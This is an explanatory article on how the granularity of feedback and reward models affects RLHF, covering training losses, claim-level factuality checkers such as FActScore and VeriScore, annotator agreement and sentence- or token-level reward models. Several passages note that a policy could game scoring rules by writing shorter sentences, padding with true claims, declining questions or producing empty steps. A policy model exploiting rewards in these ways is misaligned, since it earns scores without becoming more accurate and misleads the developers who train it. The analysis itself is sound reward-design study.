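# How the granularity of feedback and of reward models affects reward model training

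## How a reward model is trained, and the four ways its feedback can be fine or coarse

A reward model is a neural network that reads a text, usually a question and an answer, and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. AI developers train reward models on judgements from people or other AI systems, then use the scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both the judgements and the scores can be coarse (one for a whole answer) or fine (one for each sentence, for example). Researchers call this granularity. Much of their work on it concerns long factual answers, which can contain a single error among many correct statements.

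### From judgements to a trained language model

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. Next, they collect judgements of answers and train a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers a set of questions, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later work, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

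Training relies on judgements because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. These judgements can come from human annotators, stronger language models or fixed rules, all of which Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) count as sources of feedback in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*.

A policy that chases the score alone can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

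average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the answers the policy writes. Developers choose β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. If an answer scores 0.9, the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write it (a logarithm of 2), and β is 0.1, then the answer counts for 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

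Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard set-up, the policy receives its score only at the last token of the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that the reward model produces an output at every token, but the usual method discards all but the last.

### Three training losses

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the training loss, a number that measures the gap between the model's predictions and the labels. The form of the loss depends on the kind of label.

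Where the label is a choice between two answers to the same question, developers mostly use a loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength. The reward model scores both answers. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) then turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the judge prefers one to the other, and the loss is

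−ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other scores 0.5, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be −ln 0.27 = 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

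The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give a loss of 0.31, as does any other pair in which the preferred answer scores one point higher. A single Bradley–Terry score therefore means nothing by itself, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that it need not be the probability that an answer is correct. The labels are also relative. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. A pair can therefore be used for training even if both answers are wrong.

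Log loss suits yes/no labels, such as "this sentence is true". The reward model outputs a probability p, and the loss is −ln p if the label is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no. With p = 0.8, a true sentence gives a loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 and a false one gives −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The output represents the probability of being correct, though training does not guarantee that it is accurate.

Mean squared error suits graded labels, which can take values between yes and no. It is the squared difference between the prediction and the label, averaged over all items. For one item, a prediction of 0.8 against a label of 0.5 gives a squared error of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. *FoRAG* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a study of a system that answers questions from web pages, used log loss for yes/no labels and squared error where combining several verdicts produced fractional labels.

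Raw values of different losses are not comparable. On the same yes/no labels, a useless reward model that outputs 0.5 for everything has a log loss of 0.69 and a squared error of 0.25. Summing the loss over sentences, as Cai and colleagues do in their formulas, also makes the total grow with the number of sentences.

### Preference accuracy

Researchers often report a reward model's quality as preference accuracy, the share of held-out answer pairs (pairs not used in training) in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing gives 50 per cent.

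Accuracy and loss can rank two reward models differently, even on the same pairs, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each score difference, while loss also depends on its size. Suppose model A scores the preferred answer higher by 0.1 on each of four pairs. Its accuracy is 100 per cent and its mean Bradley–Terry loss is 0.64. Model B scores the preferred answer higher by 3 on three of the pairs and lower by 1 on the fourth. Its accuracy is only 75 per cent, but its mean loss is 0.36, much better than A's. Training loss has a further weakness, because a model can lower it by memorising the pairs it trains on. According to Lambert, developers usually pass over the data only once for this reason.

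Reward models' accuracy can be low in practice. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models with the pairwise loss, one on annotators' overall preferences between answers and the other on which answer left out less information. The answers came from T5-large, a small language model by later standards. The overall-preference model reached 57.2 per cent accuracy and the completeness model 70.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the completeness pairs may have been easier.

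Measuring the preference accuracy of a reward model that labels single sentences true or false requires combining its sentence scores into one score per answer. Wu and colleagues instead reported classification accuracy for theirs, which labelled 77.8 per cent of sentences correctly, so this figure is not comparable with the 57.2.

### Four choices that share one name

Papers use "granularity" for at least four separate choices:

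- the unit that the judge assesses, which may be a whole answer, a sentence or a single claim (evaluation granularity);
- the unit to which the reward model gives a score, which may be a whole answer, a segment such as a sentence, or a token (reward-model granularity);
- the number of criteria, such as relevance and completeness, that get marks of their own;
- the number of grades on the label, from a bare yes or no up to a long scale.

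Two papers can therefore both report that finer feedback helped even though they changed different things. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) use "granularity" to mean the number of points on a rating scale. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses it for whether sentences or tokens receive the reward. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a single score for a caption with scores built from its claims and calls the difference "reward granularity". In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) apply the term to tokens, reasoning steps, whole responses and checklist items. Other authors distinguish some of these choices. Cai and colleagues define evaluation granularity and reward-model granularity separately, and Wu and colleagues separate the density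 of the scores from the number of error categories.

The choices are independent. In *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset for training language models, annotators rated each response on five attributes from 0 to 4. This feedback is fine in its criteria and grades but as coarse as possible in the unit judged, which is the whole response.

A short answer makes the differences concrete. Asked about the Eiffel Tower, a language model writes:

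The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and is made of wrought iron. It opened in 1889 and is 500 metres tall. It is named after the engineer Gustave Eiffel.

A claim is a statement with a single piece of factual information. The first two sentences each contain two claims, and the third contains one. Four of these five claims are true, but the one about the tower's height is false, since the tower is about 330 metres tall.

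| Choice | Coarse record | Finer record |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | Whole answer: false | By sentence: true, false, true. By claim: true, true; true, false; true |
| Unit scored | One score, at the last token | Three scores, one at the end of each sentence, or a score at every token |
| Number of criteria | One overall mark | Factuality: fail. Relevance: pass. Completeness: pass |
| Number of grades | "Not correct" | 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 |

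How good the answer looks depends on the unit judged. It is 80 per cent factual when judged by claims and 67 per cent when judged by sentences, and it fails when judged as a whole. Someone who judges claims must also decide how to combine those judgements into a label for the sentence. Cai and colleagues list the average, the minimum and the maximum as options. For the second sentence these give 0.5, 0 and 1, so the maximum hides the error.

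A reward model can score units of a different size from those that were labelled. Cai and colleagues can train a reward model to score tokens without any token labels. They combine the token scores into one number per sentence and compare it with the sentence's label. Outcome reward models, which score complete solutions to problems in mathematics and similar fields, often copy the label for the whole solution onto every token. In the Eiffel Tower example, this would label "Paris" as false as well as "500". Copying the label adds no information about where the error is, so the reward model has to learn that from patterns across many answers.

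Scores for separate criteria are usually combined back into one number, because the policy needs a single quantity to maximise. Shan and Shao give the common formula, which multiplies each criterion's score by its weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 for factuality and 0.25 each for relevance and completeness, the answer gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. Averaging two claims can also give a squared-error label of 0.5, but that number has a different meaning.

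The table's grade of 2 follows the wording of *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor to HelpSteer, where a 2 for correctness means a mix of correct and incorrect information. Comparisons between two answers can also be graded. Any preference label would show that a corrected version giving 330 metres is better than the original, but an ordinal label, one with ordered grades, also shows whether it is "slightly better" or "much better". Kagrecha and colleagues found AI training projects collecting feedback on scales of 3 to 19 points. According to Lambert, most developers then discard the extra grades and train only on which answer was preferred.

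### The basic trade-off

Finer labels show more precisely where an answer is wrong. A single "false" on the Eiffel Tower answer covers all 29 words, so training on it may discourage the policy from mentioning wrought iron as much as from giving the wrong height. Labeling each sentence narrows the error to nine words, and labeling each claim narrows it to the height itself. A policy could learn to tell the two claims apart from overall labels alone, but it would need more of them.

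Finer labels may take more time to train on and to collect. The claim-level version of FoRAG took 67.7 per cent more training time than standard RLHF, although Cai and colleagues measured a simple implementation that scored sentences one after another and expected a better one to close some of the gap. Annotation time varies with the task. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, a study of reward models for generated images by Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), annotators took 53 seconds on average to say which of two images they preferred overall, and 186 seconds in total to answer the same question about eight attributes separately. For text, Wu and colleagues found that annotators spent about six minutes per question whether they marked errors in one answer or made six comparisons among four answers. Whether the two kinds of feedback really take equal time therefore depends on how much preference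 data one thinks a question needs.

Finer feedback may also be noisier. Wu and colleagues' annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the researchers chose the sentence as their unit. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), which covers reward models that score each step of a solution, also describes step-level signals as noisier than a single score for the outcome and easier to exploit with long but empty steps.

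Coarse labels can also be noisy. In Cai and colleagues' test on Chinese answers, two rounds of human annotation agreed on the factuality of 69.5 per cent of whole answers and 93.1 per cent of sentences. This gap is weaker evidence for sentence labels than it looks, because most sentences are true. If 93 in 100 are true, two annotators who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree about 87 per cent of the time.

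Finally, a fine label can measure the wrong thing. Separate marks for spelling, tone and layout would be finer than one overall mark, but none of them would cover the 500 metres. Collins and colleagues trained some reward models directly on people's overall ratings of about 5,000 images, and others to predict attributes such as "photorealistic" first and then the overall rating from those. The direct models predicted held-out ratings better, and were cheaper to train if labelling each attribute costs as much as labelling an overall rating. They then built an artificial rating out of three known attributes. Reward models that learned those three beat the direct ones, while reward models that learned only other attributes did far worse. An AI system supplied the attribute scores in both experiments, so poor attribute labels may explain part of the first result.

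## Judging whole answers, sentences or single claims

Checking facts by hand is expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short machine-written biographies claim by claim, at about $4 per biography. Researchers who need thousands of labels to train a reward model therefore often use a language model to do the checking.

### From an answer to its labels

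Making a factuality label from claims takes four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into sentences.
2. A language model breaks each sentence into claims.
3. A language model checks each claim against evidence, such as an encyclopaedia, search results or the documents that the policy drew on.
4. A fixed rule combines the verdicts on the claims into one label per sentence.

A judge who labels sentences directly skips steps 2 and 4. For a whole-answer label, the judge reads everything and gives one verdict.

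To check an answer, Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the numbered segments of the answer and the reference documents. They instructed it to pass any segment that conveys no specific information, such as "the method is as follows", and to fail any segment containing a detail that it could not find in or infer from the question or the documents. In the instructions' example about nuclear power, one segment fails because it gives the number of reactors as 440, while a document gives 410. Another fails partly because it ranks France, China, Japan and Russia by number of reactors, which the documents do not do.

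The ranking might well be correct. This kind of label records whether the documents support a statement, so a true statement fails if the documents leave it out. Min and colleagues deliberately make the same choice because they argue that truthfulness should depend on a source that readers trust, since sources can conflict.

In the Eiffel Tower answer, the only false claim is the height of 500 metres. The whole-answer label is therefore 0. The sentence labels depend on the method:

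| Method | Paris; wrought iron | Opened in 1889; 500 metres tall | Named after Eiffel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on claims | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Sentence judged directly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum of the claims | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the claims | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maximum of the claims | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What each combining rule rewards

Cai and colleagues merge the separated claims again because extraction breaks the link between a claim and the words of the answer. The extractor writes a new sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is 500 metres tall", which appears nowhere in the original. A reward has to be assigned to particular tokens, and the new sentence does not show which ones. So the judge may identify the height as wrong, but the reward model learns only that a nine-word sentence contains an error.

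Scoring a sentence by the minimum of its claim scores rewards only sentences with no errors, and one false claim lowers the score as much as five. This rule also favours short sentences. If each claim independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, a sentence with one claim passes 90 per cent of the time and a sentence with five passes only 59 per cent. A policy could raise its average score by writing shorter sentences, without getting more facts right.

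If the judge never made mistakes, the minimum over a sentence's claims would always match the label from judging the sentence directly, and splitting the sentence would add nothing. Under this rule, splitting can therefore help only by making the checking more accurate, because a judge may overlook one wrong detail in a long sentence.

The mean is the share of claims that are true, so it distinguishes a sentence with one false claim among several true ones from a sentence that is entirely false. But padding a sentence with true claims can inflate its mean. If the second sentence also mentioned that the tower is in France and has a lift, its label would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 even though the height would still be wrong.

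Scoring a sentence by the maximum of its claim scores rewards any sentence with at least one true claim, so a policy could attach a false claim to every true one without lowering its reward. This method therefore seems to have little use in training for factuality.

The mean also depends on how the extractor divides a sentence. In Cai and colleagues' extraction instructions, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes eight claims. Three of them overlap: he was the Command Module Pilot, he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If only the year were wrong, one claim would be false and the mean would be 0.875. If he had not been the pilot at all, all three would be false and the mean would be 0.625. The larger error sensibly gets the lower score, but only because the claims happen to be worded this way. Another example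 turns a sentence about a music producer into ten claims, three of which state only that Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift are artists. If the producer had never worked with any of them, the sentence could still score 0.7.

In Cai and colleagues' training runs, claim labels performed slightly better than sentence labels. The difference could come from partial marks, more accurate checking, or both.

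### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three tools have shaped how researchers extract and check claims, and each tries to repair faults in the one before.

*FActScore* (2023) argued for judging single claims. Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based Perplexity for biographies of 183 people, and checked the results against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40 per cent of them mixed supported and unsupported claims. A yes/no label doesn't show that part of such a sentence is right. A label for partial support would, but *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, describes that label as subjective.

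A system's FActScore is the share of its claims that the source supports, averaged over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 and Perplexity 71.5. The score covers only what a system writes, so a system can raise it by writing less or by declining difficult questions.

The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but about 70 per cent of the disagreements between annotators still concerned claims that were open to debate, such as whether Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. Wikipedia lists him as an inventor in its article title because of the metal detector, although Alexander Graham Bell had invented such a device decades earlier. Wikipedia also has gaps. Of 30 claims about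 little-known people that it did not support, Min and colleagues found support for three elsewhere on the web.

Min and colleagues also automated the check by retrieving Wikipedia passages and asking a language model whether each claim was true or false. For ChatGPT's biographies, one version used a small Llama model together with a test of how probable the claim's words were. It estimated the score at 58.7 per cent, close to the human figure of 58.3, while a version with ChatGPT as the judge gave 65.1. But ChatGPT was better at identifying the individual unsupported claims, with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.71. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged claims that really lack support and the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags.) The Llama version's average was closer because its errors in the two directions largely cancelled out. That is fine when the aim is to rank systems,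 but a reward model is trained on the individual labels, so the judge with the more accurate average may provide worse training data.

FActScore's extractor processes one sentence at a time, so its claims can lose their context. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game." The missing name does little harm if the checker uses only the Wikipedia article on the right person, but it makes the claim nearly useless as a web search query.

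SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and so had to deal with this problem. It added a step that rewrites each claim to replace vague references with names, and another that drops claims irrelevant to the question. Both steps take time and money, and the relevance check made mistakes. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts, it dropped 11 per cent of 211 claims, and 58 per cent of the dropped claims were relevant. For a question about beautifully decorated castles, it discarded the construction dates of a castle that the answer gave as an example.

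SAFE also kept FActScore's extraction instructions almost unchanged. Those instructions suit biographies, in which nearly every sentence states a fact. From other kinds of text, SAFE extracted claims that no web page can confirm, such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", and one that needs no confirmation, "3.2 is a number". Unconfirmable claims lower a text's score and trivial ones raise it, but neither has much to do with how accurate the text is. SAFE also split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

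VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own tool, changes how claims are extracted. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the question if there is one. It keeps only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results.

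Three annotators compared the claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The test favoured VeriScore somewhat, because Song and colleagues asked the annotators to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which they had designed VeriScore to produce, and ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money. But given the wide margin, a fairer test would probably not have reversed the result.

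The smallest possible unit is not always the best one to judge, because some statements lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that a 1968 championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether one strengthened the other. VeriScore's claims can be longer than FActScore's, which brings them closer to whole sentences. In samples of 200, claims from VeriScore's extractor averaged 12 words and FActScore's averaged 7, though VeriScore's came from explanatory answers and FActScore's from biographies.

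VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" both when search results contradict it and when they leave it undecided. Human annotators checked 320 claims against the search results and found 55 per cent supported, 3 per cent contradicted and 42 per cent undecided. On these figures, 94 per cent of "unsupported" labels would go to undecided claims. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 of the undecided claims, confirming one and finding weak evidence against another. A policy trained on such labels would learn to favour statements that web pages repeat almost word for word, and to avoid explanations and causal claims, which search results seldom settle.

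VeriScore also penalises answers that say too little. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which still uses it as the main measure of factuality, now with GPT-5 doing the work, writes precision as

P = supported claims / all claims

Recall compares the supported claims with a target number K:

R = min(supported claims / K, 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if there are no supported claims. With K = 8, the Eiffel Tower answer has a precision of 4/5 = 0.8 and a recall of 4/8 = 0.5, so it scores 0.62. The statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has perfect precision but scores 0.22. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the systems' responses. They concede that this favours long answers and can penalise a short one that fully answers the question.

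Later tools mostly refine the same procedure. *VeriFastScore* (2025) aims to make VeriScore faster. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces an extractor called Claimify, which identifies sentences that remain ambiguous even in context. The source text implied 99 per cent of the claims that Claimify extracted. Extraction remains imperfect, though. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that 24 of 300 items that VeriScore extracted as claims were not claims.

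### How far judges agree

Finer labels are of little use if annotators disagree on them. Cai and colleagues tested agreement by having 200 Chinese examples labelled twice, each time by an annotator chosen at random from a group of ten. The two rounds agreed more often on sentences than on whole answers, partly because most sentences are true, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

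κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the same share q of items passes in each round, chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)². Cai and colleagues do not give q for the 200 examples, but the pass rates for their starting model are a reasonable stand-in. GPT-4 judged 65.83 per cent of that model's Chinese answers and 93.45 per cent of sentences to be factual.

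| | Whole answers | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 69.5% | 93.1% |
| Chance agreement | 55.0% | 87.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.44 |

The gap of almost 24 percentage points shrinks to a modest difference between two rather low values. Even that difference depends heavily on the share of sentences that are factual. If 90 per cent were factual, kappa for sentences would be 0.62, but at 95 per cent it would be 0.27, below the value for whole answers.

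Cai and colleagues attribute the low agreement on whole answers to the difficulty of comparing two long texts. But most of it may arise because a single disputed sentence can change the verdict on an entire answer. Suppose an answer has six sentences, roughly the number that makes the two assumed shares consistent. A sentence passes in each round 93.45 per cent of the time, and in both rounds 90 per cent of the time. If the sentences are independent, the whole answer passes in each round 66.6 per cent of the time and in both 53.1 per cent of the time. The two rounds then disagree on 2 × (66.6 − 53.1) = 27 per cent of answers and agree on 73 per cent, not far from the observed 69.5. This is only a rough check, because real answers were probably longer, with errors clustered in some of them.

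GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 77.0 per cent of answers and 95.5 per cent of sentences, more often than the humans agreed with each other. Assuming the same shares as before, kappa is 0.49 for answers and 0.63 for sentences. The raw figure for sentences again makes agreement look better than it is, because a judge that passed every sentence would match the humans about 93 per cent of the time.

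Wu and colleagues offer better evidence for sentence labels. Two annotators each marked errors in the same 300 examples, and they agreed 92 per cent of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. When they disagreed about an error's exact boundaries, they may still have found the same error. In the Eiffel Tower answer, for example, one person might mark "500" and another "is 500 metres tall".

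That is almost the same raw figure as in the Chinese test, but it shows stronger agreement beyond chance, because these sentences were wrong far more often. In the training data for the factuality reward model, 1,600 of 5,011 sentences had a factual error. Chance agreement at that rate is 57 per cent, which gives a kappa of about 0.8. The true kappa is probably a little lower, because the count leaves out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. The annotators also agreed on 85 per cent of whole answers when asked whether any information was missing. Since 75 per cent of answers lacked something, kappa for that question is about 0.6. The lower kappa may not come from judging whole answers instead of sentences, however, because missing information may be harder to judge than factual errors.

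For single claims, Min and colleagues report agreement of 96 per cent on InstructGPT's biographies, 90 per cent on ChatGPT's and 88 per cent on Perplexity's. Their annotators chose between "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant". Correcting for how often each label occurred gives kappas of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. These values are high, but they come from experienced fact-checkers working on biographies, which Min and colleagues chose because their facts are easy to check. They also measure agreement only on the verdicts. Other annotators had already settled the list of claims by revising one that InstructGPT generated, splitting claims in 18 per cent of cases and merging them in 34 per cent.

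## Reward models that score the whole answer, each sentence or each token

A reward model that gives a whole answer one score doesn't show which sentences are good or bad, even if judges marked each one. Researchers have built reward models that score each sentence, each short run of words or each token. Most of these models learn from preferences between whole answers, because labels for smaller units are scarce.

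### Where the score is read and how the policy receives it

Most reward models are language models whose last layer outputs a number instead of predicting the next word. They process text from left to right, so the number at each token depends only on the question and the answer up to that point. A whole-answer model uses the number at the last token, a sentence-level model uses the numbers at the end of each sentence, and a token-level model uses all of them.

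During training, the policy receives a reward for every token it wrote:

reward at a token = segment score − β × ln(P / P₀)

The segment score counts only at the last token of a segment and is 0 everywhere else. P is the probability that the policy gave to the token, and P₀ is the starting model's probability for it. Adding up the rewards gives the total for the answer:

total = sum of segment scores − β × ln(P of answer / P₀ of answer)

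*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) maximises the average of this total. If the whole answer is a single segment, the sum has one term, at the last token, and the formula describes ordinary training.

Splitting the score changes which tokens get credit, because the algorithm credits each token with the rewards given at that token or later. The reward model might give the three sentences of the Eiffel Tower answer 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and give 0.9 to each sentence of a version with the correct height.

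| Reward still to come | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Corrected answer | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Difference | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Difference if the whole total arrives at the end | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With sentence scores, the penalty for the wrong height no longer applies to the third sentence. It still applies to the first, since an early sentence can lead to a later mistake. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, can reduce the penalty on the first sentence with a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come.

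A single reward at the end of a text seems to become harder to learn from as texts get longer. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to write a string of words that helps another model classify film reviews. With strings of 5 tokens, accuracy was 92.6 per cent using token rewards and 90.5 per cent using an earlier method with one final reward. With 20 tokens, the figures were 80.9 and 65.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues did not retune the earlier method for long strings, so poor settings may explain some of the wider gap.

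### Fine scores from coarse labels

To learn sentence or token scores from whole-answer preferences, the reward model first scores every unit in both answers. A rule f then combines each answer's scores into one, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the results:

loss = −ln σ(f(scores in preferred answer) − f(scores in rejected answer))

Suppose f averages the sentence scores, which are 0.9 and 0.7 for the preferred answer and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 for the rejected one. The averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the loss is −ln σ(0.8 − 0.4) ≈ 0.51. Training then raises both scores in the preferred answer and lowers all three in the rejected one.

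The choice of f matters because a sum favours long texts. In Yang and colleagues' example, two texts are equally good and every token scores 1, but the 5-token text totals 5 and the 15-token text totals 15. Yang and colleagues compared four choices of f by training T5-small, a small model even in 2023, to summarise news. On one set of articles, averaging gave a ROUGE-1 score (a measure of the words shared with a reference summary) of 40.94, compared with 40.78 for a "soft minimum", 40.70 for summing and 39.98 for a "soft maximum".

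Yang and colleagues' soft minimum formula favours short texts, although they attribute its good result partly to its not depending on length. If n tokens all score r, the soft minimum is r − τ ln n, apart from a constant multiplier. With their setting of τ = 2, tripling n lowers this value by 2.2, while token scores only range from 0 to 1.

Whatever the rule for combining scores, the loss depends only on the combined score, and many sets of sentence or token scores give the same one. Sentence scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 average 0.6, as do three scores of 0.6. In the Eiffel Tower pair, the original and the corrected answer are identical up to the wrong number, so a left-to-right model must score them identically up to that point. After that, it can lower the original's score at "500", at the next full stop or in the harmless sentence about Gustave Eiffel, all with the same loss. Other pairs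 narrow the options, for instance if the harmless sentence also appears in preferred answers, but nothing guarantees that the model will lower the score at the error.

This constraint can be loose in ordinary reward models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports that models built from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 picked the preferred answer 84 to 94 per cent of the time when their scores were read at the last token, but only 48 to 60 per cent of the time, close to guessing, when they were read halfway through each answer. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the first half of an answer may not show which one is better, but a change to the loss recovered much of it.

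The changed loss produces what the paper calls a temporally coherent reward model. It adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss:

0.01 × sum of (output at token − output at last token)²

0.1 × sum of (output at token − output at next token)²

Training treats the later output in each bracket as fixed, so the earlier one moves towards it. The average minimises squared error, so each output comes to approximate the average final score of answers that begin the same way.

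| Base model | Last token: ordinary | Last token: coherent | Halfway: ordinary | Halfway: coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

The penalties made the earlier outputs far more informative, mostly in the larger models, but barely improved accuracy on complete answers. In one example, a policy lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The coherent model's output drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a coherent model trained on mathematics scored 44.9, and the best other model that learned only from final results scored 43.2. A 7B model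 trained on labels for each step scored 73.5, so the penalties are a poor substitute for step labels.

In the PPO experiments, the policy still received only the score at the last token. The reward model's outputs at earlier tokens served as the value model, so there was no need to train a separate one. When the coherent model was frozen and used as both reward model and value model, peak memory fell by 27 per cent and the time per training step by 19 per cent. A language-model judge preferred the coherent version's answers 33.7 per cent of the time and the ordinary version's 34.3 per cent, but that comparison used a variant with a small trainable add-on, which saved the memory but not the time. For the frozen version, the evidence of equal quality comes from another reward model's scores.

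### A sentence-level reward model

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* that a token is too small to judge because it often has no clear meaning alone, whereas people naturally grade an essay piece by piece. They use a neural network to split answers into sentences rather than splitting at full stops, which also occur in decimals and computer code.

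The output at the end of the second sentence reflects the first sentence too. Qiu and colleagues therefore score a sentence by the change it causes:

score of sentence i = output after sentence i − output after sentence i − 1

If the output is 0 after the question and then 1.0, 0.4 and 1.2 after the three sentences, the sentence scores are 1.0, −0.6 and 0.8.

Simply adding these scores would defeat the purpose. The sum is 1.2, which is just the last output minus the first. If the output after the second sentence were −5 instead of 0.4, the sum would still be 1.2, so training would put no constraint on that output. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by learning a weight for each sentence:

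weight of sentence i = exp(q · kᵢ) / sum over all sentences j of exp(q · kⱼ)

Here q is a list of numbers that the model computes from the whole answer, and kᵢ is a similar list computed from the text up to the end of sentence i. The product q · kᵢ is larger when the two lists match better, and the weights always add up to 1. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the answer scores 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.14. The output after the second sentence now affects the total, so training on preferences can change that output. The preferences still do not determine it, because the model can also fit them by changing the weights.

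Qiu and colleagues trained the sentence-level model, as well as a whole-answer model and a token-level model, from Llama 3.1 8B on the same 64,000 pairs of answers. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, the sentence-level model's preference accuracy was 2.7 per cent higher than the whole-answer model's, which presumably means percentage points. Its lead on reasoning questions was 7.1. If the average gives RewardBench's four categories equal weight, reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the overall lead, and the lead in the other three categories averaged only about 1.2.

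They then used the reward models to train policies. The table shows the share of AlpacaEval questions on which the language model DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward model | Policy receives | Wins, 3B policy | Length, 3B | Wins, 8B policy | Length, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | One score | 71.6% | 467 | 69.3% | 1,587 |
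| Whole answer | Differences between sentence ends | 54.9% | 219 | 68.8% | 1,437 |
| Sentence | One combined score | 77.3% | 623 | 70.9% | 1,550 |
| Sentence | Sentence scores | 78.4% | 558 | 75.7% | 1,447 |
| Token | Token scores | 70.1% | 2,190 | 73.6% | 2,105 |

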